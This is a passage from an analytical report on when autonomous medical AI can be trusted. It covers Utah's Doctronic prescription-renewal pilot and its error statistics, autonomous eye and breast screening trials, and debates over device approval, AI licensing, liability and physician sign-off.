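For large n, p is roughly 3 divided by n.

| Reviews with no serious error | 95% upper limit on the serious error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
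| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A perfect phase one would therefore still be compatible with a serious error rate of about one in 84. Perfect results for all 1,250 patients in the first two phases would lower that upper limit to about one in 418. At that rate, a service that issued 100,000 renewals a year would make about 240 serious errors. The true rate could be far lower, but 1,250 cases are too few to show it.

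These limits also assume that reviewers catch every serious error. If they caught only half, the upper limit after 250 clean reviews would double to about 2.4%. The limits apply only to the mix of drugs in the sample. If only 10 of the 250 patients took apixaban, the reviews would provide very little evidence about that drug, because its upper limit would be 26%.

Repeat patients weaken the evidence further. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. Under the amended rule, 250 prescriptions could come from far fewer than 250 people, and an error about one patient's kidney function could affect several of their prescriptions.

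Phase three would produce evidence slowly. Suppose the service issues 1,000 renewals a month and two of them are seriously wrong. A random 5% sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one. Over a year, with 24 such errors, the chance of finding at least one rises to 71%. A 10% sample would raise the yearly chance to 92%, but most of the affected patients would already have received their tablets.

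### The licensing board's objections

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the program immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. They argued that every renewal needs a fresh clinical assessment and warned that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

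The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). (DOPL is the licensing division and OAIP is the AI office.) Its main reason was that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. It added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and prompted many changes. It complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting, but invited the members to review the pilot's data and help assess future proposals.

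The reply defends phase one well, but it doesn't address the board's concern about later phases. In phase two, a patient may have taken the tablets before a doctor reads the case. In phase three, no doctor will read 90–95% of renewals unless someone raises a concern. The American College of Physicians objected specifically to renewals without a doctor's review at the time. It also pointed out that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition. The apixaban request, for example, reveals the overdue kidney test.

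Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, likewise argued that renewals are not a low-risk administrative task, because they can require judgement about overdue laboratory work or newly added medicines. The strongest counterargument is that patients often get less careful renewals today, or none. The AI office notes that covering clinicians often approve queued requests with little individual review, and it cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed.

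Better access would prevent only some of those deaths. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and this pilot addresses only part of that difficulty. At three months, the office had no robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about round-the-clock access and support in several languages. To settle the dispute, the state would have to go beyond agreement rates and compare AI renewals with the renewals patients would otherwise get, including how many people go without their medicine.

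### Health records and higher-risk drugs

In May the AI office considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's health record. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed apixaban in March. It doesn't reliably show the patient's latest creatinine, a recent hospital stay or a doctor's decision to stop the drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares three options:

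- **Option A:** Doctronic could renew a prescription only after retrieving the patient's record or if the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment.
- **Option B:** Doctronic would have to recommend these steps by the patient's second visit, but the patient could decline both and give a reason.
- **Option C:** Nothing would change.

The office recommended Option B. It acknowledged that records matter most for long-term conditions, which this service handles, but argued that many existing channels have no better information. A Utah pharmacist, for example, can already supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or of the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval.

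The office also worried that Option A would shut out patients who have no regular doctor, about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate. This argument is weak because those patients could take the free appointment instead. Option A would exclude only people who declined the appointment or couldn't attend.

The office also argues that records would add little because the list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The memorandum itself contradicts this by naming creatinine as relevant to metformin, which is on the list, and by later proposing laboratory checks for apixaban and for chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug.

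The proposed safeguards for apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel are much stronger than the general rules:

- Before each renewal, the service asks about bleeding, signs of bleeding in the brain, recent or planned procedures, and new use of aspirin or painkillers of ibuprofen's class.
- Any "yes" sends the request to a doctor.
- The first renewal lasts only 30 days.
- The patient must see a doctor at about day 90, who reassesses kidney function and whether the drug is still necessary. Doctors then review the case twice a year.
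- Current laboratory results must be on file before the service releases the drug.

Under these rules, the 74-year-old woman's request would go to a doctor because she takes ibuprofen, provided she mentioned it when asked. That is a good remedy for the confident error described earlier. The memorandum is unclear about whether the laboratory requirement applies to the first renewal or only after the day-90 visit. If it applies only later, a patient who doesn't take ibuprofen could get about three more months of tablets based on a fourteen-month-old kidney test. The safeguards also omit ticagrelor, another drug on the list that prevents clots and can cause bleeding.

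The memorandum also addressed liability. Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. According to the office's FAQ, companies in the program may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that covers AI.

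The state has adopted at least some of the other proposals. It removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets. The slides for the board mention better access to health records and a clearer process for certain drugs. They don't name apixaban, and the FAQ's summary of contract changes doesn't mention the anticoagulant safeguards.

### The pilot's future and its companions

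Seven months after launch, the service was still in phase one. Its first term ran until October 2026. According to the FAQ, renewal is not automatic and the office decides whether the service continues.

Utah has meanwhile authorised other pilots, each with its own limits.

| Company | What its AI may do |
|---|---|
| Legion Health | Renew existing psychiatric prescriptions |
| August AI | Renew existing prescriptions from an approved list |
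| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild acne and treat it with approved creams and other topical medicines |
| Expect Fitness | Assess patients, screen symptoms and provide physical therapy exercises |

The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two Utah health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the experiment.

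The office has also tightened its process. A working group from the licensing board now sees proposals before approval, and third-party evaluators will vet new proposals. Companies must normally reach a set rate of agreement with clinicians before review becomes lighter. This is stricter than counting 250 cases, but the rate will mean little if the company's own doctors decide what counts as agreement.

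Nolla's pilot is a bigger step than another renewal service because its system has to make the diagnosis itself, whereas a renewal starts from a prescription that a clinician has already judged suitable. Even a long record of safe renewals would be poor evidence that an AI system can diagnose safely, so each new task needs its own period of full review.

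## Conditions for trusting a system with higher-stakes care

Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is how far the system deserves it. One can exist without the other. Physicians in the automation-bias experiments trusted recommendations that were wrong, while autonomous eye screening may be trustworthy but little trusted. The FDA authorised two such systems, in 2018 and 2020, after prospective trials. Several years later they accounted for less than 0.1% of diabetic eye screening in the United States, according to *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026). Several of these researchers work for AEYE Health, which makes a competing system. Marketing can raise trust without making a system safer, so a hospital should ask for evidence of trustworthiness, and for more of it when the stakes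 are higher.

### What makes the stakes higher

The stakes of a decision depend on how severe the harm from an error could be, whether that harm is reversible, how long the error could go unnoticed, and how many patients the same fault could affect.

The last two multiply each other. Suppose a software fault harms one patient in every 1,000 decisions, and a service makes 500 decisions a day. If someone notices within two days, the fault harms about one patient. If nobody notices for six months, it harms about 90. A doctor who kept making the same mistake would harm only their own patients.

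Four decisions compare roughly as follows.

| Decision | Severity of a serious error | Reversibility | Time to notice | Patients exposed to one fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | Usually mild, but a stroke or major bleed with apixaban | A doctor can change the dose but can't undo a stroke | Days to months | Everyone who renews that drug |
| New prescription | From a rash to a fatal reaction | Often reversible by stopping the drug | Minutes to weeks | Everyone with that complaint |
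| Emergency triage | Death or permanent disability | Often irreversible within hours | Hours, which may be too late | Everyone who contacts the service |
| Cancer diagnosis | Death from a missed cancer, or needless surgery | Poor in both directions | Months to years for a missed cancer | A whole screening programme |

Clinical tasks have no single ranking by risk, because triage leaves the least time to correct an error, while a fault in cancer screening could go unnoticed for longest. The type of decision matters less than the particular drug or disease. A new prescription for acne cream is probably safer than a renewal of apixaban, although a renewal sounds more routine. Utah's acne pilot is accordingly narrow. It lasts one year and covers only mild to moderate acne, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026). TechSpot's headline describes prescribing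 "without direct human oversight", but WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must still review every case.

### Autonomous eye screening

IDx-DR is the best precedent for a clinical AI system that acts alone. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness. One algorithm checks whether the photographs are good enough, and a second looks for disease. The system then reports whether it detected more than mild disease, or that the images are inadequate. It determines who needs an eye specialist but does not choose a treatment.

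*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The team, which had ties to the system's maker, froze the software and set performance targets before the trial. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs for the AI system, and an independent reading centre graded more detailed images taken by professional photographers.

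Of the 852 participants with a complete reference grading, 33 (3.9%) got no result because of poor image quality. Among the other 819, IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5%. IDx-DR then became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images.

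The FDA cleared a second system, EyeArt, in 2020. In a much larger test in England, it detected 95.7% of referable disease in 30,405 screening episodes, according to the review in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. A third system, AEYE-DS, needs only one photograph per eye and has two FDA approvals, for a desktop and a handheld camera.

| Trial | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Specificity | No result |
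|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, 2018 | 87% (82–91%) | 91% | 3.9% |
| AEYE-DS, desktop camera | 93% (83–97%) | 91% | 0.9% |
| AEYE-DS, handheld camera | 93% (80–97%) | 89% | Under 1% |

AEYE-DS left a smaller share of patients without a result than its predecessors did. This improvement is clearer than the gain in accuracy that Dvey-Aharon and colleagues describe. AEYE-DS may be more accurate, but the confidence intervals overlap and the trials enrolled different patients.

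In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara obtained European certification for software that can close a breast screening case without a radiologist looking at it, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The software may report only the mammograms it rates clearly normal, and at least one radiologist still reads each of the others.

The evidence for Vara is less direct than the evidence for IDx-DR. Femtech Insider identifies the German PRAIM study, described earlier, as the company's own. Radiologists in that study still read the mammograms that the software had marked as normal, so the higher detection rate doesn't show what happens when nobody reads them. A more relevant figure would be the number of cancers in women whose mammograms were marked normal, including cancers that appeared before the next screen.

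### Five premises

The argument for letting a system handle cases alone has five premises:

1. Errors among the cases it handles alone are rare enough for the harm at stake.
2. This holds for its present patients, for each group of them, and for the software version in use.
3. The cases it withholds reach a capable clinician in time.
4. An outsider could discover if any of this stopped being true.
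5. Someone can halt the system and is answerable for the harm it causes.

All five have to hold. A very accurate system is still unsafe if the cases it withholds sit in an unread inbox.

### How rare errors must be

Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy is good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said, as quoted in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026). The acceptable error rate depends on the stakes, so no single percentage can be the answer.

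IDx-DR missed 25 of 198 people with disease, or about one in eight. That miss rate would be indefensible for heart attacks, but retinopathy usually develops over years, and patients should be examined again the following year. The system could miss the same faint signs again, so the chance of missing a patient with disease twice in a row is probably higher than the 1.6% expected if misses were independent. More reassuringly, the system flagged 37 of 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

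Whether an error rate is acceptable also depends on the alternative. The trial's reference standard, which used specialist photographers and graders, approximates an ideal clinician, and IDx-DR falls short of it. IDx-DR looks better against average clinicians, because ophthalmologists in three earlier studies detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases on the same grading scale, though the comparison is rough because the patients were different. Many people get no examination at all, and Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule.

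Supporters of AI renewals make a similar point about access. Mello (2026) notes in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that many patients face physical or financial barriers to seeing a doctor, and that many long-term prescriptions change little. But comparing a system with no care sets a very low bar, and a state could use that comparison to justify a second-rate service for people who might otherwise have got an appointment. The fairest comparison, as in the dispute over Utah's pilot, is with the care that a system's actual users would have received without it.

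Agreement with physicians can also be a misleading measure of correctness, as the eye trial shows. Cross-sectional scans revealed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 participants, but expert graders recognised it in only 6 of them from photographs. IDx-DR flagged 16 of the 19, though possibly because of other signs. A trial that treated the graders' reading of the photographs as the truth could have counted some of those correct alarms as errors.

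No equivalent scan can check a prescription renewal. In Utah, the software agreed with the company's doctors 91% of the time, but the doctors could miss the same problems it does. Bleeds and strokes are rare and slow to appear, whereas a second opinion takes minutes, so measuring agreement is a good way to reject a poor system early. To justify removing the doctor, a developer should also show what happened to the patients.

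Showing that severe harms are rare takes many patients. When no errors occur, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases, as in the Utah calculation, so showing that fatal errors are rarer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without one. If one fatal error did occur, the required number would rise to about 47,000.

Doctors don't have to treat 30,000 patients flawlessly before starting work. One reason to hold software to this stricter standard is that every copy of a program makes the same mistakes, while doctors' mistakes vary. Developers can make the standard easier to meet by using fixed rules to exclude the drugs and symptoms for which a fatal error is plausible, because the limit on less severe harms can be looser. Doctors would have to keep reviewing decisions in the remaining high-risk cases while the evidence accumulates.

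### The same patients and the same software

Before the trial, a nearly identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, compared with 87% for IDx-DR in the trial's clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to a stricter reference standard and partly to photographs being taken by staff with four hours of training. A regulator relying on the laboratory result would have expected the system to miss 3 of every 100 cases, but it missed 13.

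The best evidence for the second premise is therefore a prospective test at the kind of site that will use the system, with results for each patient group. The trial found no significant effect of race or sex on sensitivity. But Black participants made up 47% of the 73 people whose results the researchers couldn't analyse, compared with 28% of the rest. The software had rejected the images of 33 of the 73, and the other 40 lacked a complete reference grading. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant racial difference between the analysed and unanalysed groups, perhaps because they tested many small categories at once. If only the two shares are compared, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 1,000 times. It deserved a closer look because abstention can affect some patient groups more than others, as described earlier.

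The amount of testing a software update needs can depend on the size of the change. Developers object that software changes faster than anyone can run trials, and a new trial for every update would delay improvements, including safety fixes. A small update might need only a replay of stored cases. When the maker of IDx-DR paired a new version with a cheaper handheld camera that captures less of the retina, it ran another prospective study. That study, *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, enrolled patients at eight primary care sites and took nine months, which seems a reasonable delay for a change of that size.

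### What happens to withheld cases

Of the 33 people for whom IDx-DR gave no result, 10 had more than mild disease, which brings the total with that level of disease to 208. Screening finds 183 of them (88%) if all 33 people without a result see a specialist, but only 173 (83%) if none do, which is below the trial's target for sensitivity. Whether the software meets the target can therefore depend on whether the clinic refers the 4% of patients who get no result.

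The trial did not measure whether patients reached a specialist. A clinic could measure this by recording how many appointments patients kept after a referral or an inadequate image, and how long they waited.

Clinics most want autonomous systems where specialists are scarce, so there may be no clinician to see the patients for whom the system withholds a result. But the system also frees some specialist time. In the trial, IDx-DR flagged 238 of 852 people and gave no result for another 33, so 271 would have needed a specialist and the other two thirds would not. The share needing a specialist should be lower in ordinary practice, because the trial deliberately recruited extra high-risk patients. If local specialists can't see even that many people, the clinic should expand their capacity before it expands the screening.

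### Noticing when something changes

A system that works alone produces less evidence about how well it performs. The *Active Learning* review notes that moving clinicians out of the process increases throughput but removes continual feedback. While a radiologist reads every mammogram, each disagreement with the software is a warning of a possible error. Once the software closes cases alone, the cancers it misses may be found only when patients develop symptoms.

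Vara uses a monitoring system that sets the threshold at each site and tracks daily performance and changes in the mammography equipment, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. This would probably catch a faulty scanner quickly. But the company is monitoring its own product, and an outsider would also need radiologists to read a random sample of closed cases. If one closed mammogram in 2,000 shows a cancer that a radiologist would have recognised, a check of 1,000 closed cases would have only a 39% chance of finding at least one. Raising that chance to 95% would require checking about 6,000.

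*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. This is a fair objection to uniform rules, since 6,000 readings would be excessive for software that recommends acne cream, but it is a weak one for a programme on the scale of PRAIM.

### Who can stop the system and who pays

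To show that someone can halt a system, an operator can run a drill in which it switches the software off for a day and checks that every request reaches a clinician. Showing who is accountable for harm is harder, because that often depends on contracts that patients never see.

The manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians who use it. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional. Bettelheim reports that the developer of software that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability in an Alabama wrongful-death case because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. That defence should be much weaker for an autonomous system, since no doctor makes the decision.

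In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance, and hospitals or insurers to be responsible if they require doctors to use a product that causes harm. The AMA is defending its members' interests, but it has a good argument, because a doctor may be unable to tell that a plausible recommendation rests on incomplete laboratory results.

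The AMA's October brief on liability sets out the more general principle that responsibility should follow each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). Developers would answer for a tool's design, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise. The brief also targets indemnification clauses, which shift the cost of claims from one party to another, according to Bruce's *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (2026).

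Developer liability could raise prices or keep useful products off the market, but the maker of IDx-DR accepted liability and still sold the system. If no insurer will cover a product at an affordable price, that is a reason to doubt the first premise.

### Device approval or a licence

There are at least four positions on who should check these premises and when. The first is that autonomous AI should go through medical device approval, as IDx-DR did. AdvaMed wants the FDA to keep its current approach for generative AI, and the AMA supports risk-based FDA oversight of such devices. Approval requires evidence for a specific claim before patients depend on it, so it suits the first two premises well.

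A trial like IDx-DR's is less well suited to a general language model. IDx-DR answers one question in one of three ways, but a medical chatbot can receive any question, and no trial of 900 patients could cover them all. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, point out that most of the more than 1,000 AI tools the FDA has cleared do narrow, well-defined tasks. One way to handle a chatbot's breadth is to approve one function at a time, such as renewing a list of named drugs. AEI, a Washington think tank, worries instead that a tool might count as a device merely because it combines complex clinical data, whatever its intended use.

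Bressman and colleagues propose licensing AI as if it were a practitioner. In Penn LDI's summary of the plan, "digital boards" would receive complaints and could put a system on probation, require changes, or suspend its licence. A public database would list disciplined models. For higher-risk functions, the supervising clinician and institution would be liable, but liability would move to the developer as the system gained autonomy. Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter endorse licensing for AI that acts without supervision, partly because they expect a shortage of doctors.

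This proposal gives more weight to the fourth and fifth premises than device approval usually does. Its analogy with doctors is weak, because a doctor who passes an exam can usually be relied on to notice a missing fact, while language models with excellent exam scores often answer when they should abstain. The editorial *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* adds the practical problems of deciding who is responsible and finding regulators with enough expertise. A restricted licence with close supervision at first would reduce the risk from the weak analogy, much as residency does for new doctors.

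A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, would license companies to provide care through AI, including fully autonomous care. A full licence would sensibly require the system to perform at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. But if a state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically get a provisional two-year licence based on its own sworn statement, so its system could treat patients before anyone outside the company had checked its claims. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa.

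### Pilots and permanent sign-off

Supporters of supervised pilots argue that some evidence can only come from real use. Mello says Utah's renewal pilot deserves thoughtful analysis rather than outright dismissal. The FDA has begun its own pilot, which lets Cadence, Limbic, Dexcom and SonderMind deploy AI tools without standard marketing authorisation in return for data on how the tools perform. Critics object that the companies largely define their own safety limits, according to Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026).

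That objection applies more to the design of a pilot than to the idea itself. A pilot in which doctors check every decision before it takes effect exposes patients to little extra risk and produces the evidence needed to support the first premise. A pilot in which companies set the limits and report their own results puts patients at risk while producing much weaker evidence.

Other doctors want a permanent requirement that a clinician approve every decision. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* describes the association's policy against using AI as an independent tool for diagnosis or prescribing. The AMA has adopted a related policy that AI tools must work within a physician-led team. A clinician who signs off on a decision is responsible for it by name, and can ask about something the software didn't take into account.

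But a clinician's sign-off protects patients only if the clinician has time to think. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Perrone that he envisions doctors managing thousands more patients than they can today. A doctor who signed 1,000 renewals in an eight-hour day would have about 29 seconds for each, and automation bias would weaken the check further. Requiring sign-off permanently would also rule out autonomy, however good the evidence becomes. In eye screening, a specialist would again have to look at every photograph, which would remove much of the benefit.

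The AMA's position is less absolute than its policy on physician-led teams suggests. Its October framework for AI that takes on clinical functions states that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence", and it uses "licensure" to mean permission for a system to work in a defined clinical capacity, not to practise medicine. That would make an autonomous eye test possible while keeping a doctor in charge of emergency triage, where there is little time to correct an error.
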